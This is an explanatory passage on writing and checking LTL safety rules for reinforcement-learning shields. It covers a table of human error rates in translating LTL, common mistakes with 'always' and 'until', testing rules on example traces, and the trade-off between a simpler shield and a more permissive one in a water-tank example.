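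| Group | Translating LTL into English | Translating English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them, and designers have to write them to specify a shield. The most common writing mistake was leaving out an "always". Without its G, the bomb rule becomes ¬b ∨ X¬b ∨ XX¬b, which requires only that at least one of the first three labels be free of bombs. A robot that started on a clear cell would satisfy this formula at once, and a shield enforcing it would then let the robot stay on bombs forever.

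About half of the 57 students also misread "until" at some point, treating φ U ψ as if ψ never had to happen. For the rule ¬b U c, this error would not affect the monitor, which covers only the safety part. It would matter only if the formula were also used to guarantee that c eventually happens.

A designer can check a rule without reading its formula by running the monitor on example traces. The trace "empty, bomb, bomb, bomb" should end in the violation state. With the G missing, it does not, which reveals the error. The designer only has to know which traces the rule should forbid. Siu and colleagues recommend research on a related idea, showing people example runs next to the specification. Given the bias towards approval, the examples should include runs that ought to fail.

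### What a readable rule costs

Designers can make a rule easier to understand by making it less expressive. "Never enter a bomb" is easier to check than the two-step limit, but a robot may need those two steps to cross a bomb field.

They can also keep the rule and simplify the shield, which makes the shield somewhat less permissive. In the whole-litre version of the water tank, the full shield uses four limits for an unlocked valve. It lets the valve open at 93 litres or less, stay open at 97 or less, close at 4 or more, and stay closed at 2 or more.

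A simpler shield requires only that the valve be open below 4 litres and closed above 93. It is still safe, because it always allows at least one action and never allows one that the full shield forbids. Unlike the full shield, it forbids keeping the valve open at 94 to 97 litres and keeping it closed at 2 or 3. For an unlocked valve, the full shield allows 384 combinations of level, valve setting and action, and the simpler one allows 378.

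The tank suits a short rule because its winning region has simple boundaries. Where obstacles are scattered, a short rule may have to block large safe areas. Designers can measure this loss before training by counting the actions that the original shield allows but the simpler one blocks. Only a test with users can show whether people understand the simpler shield better.
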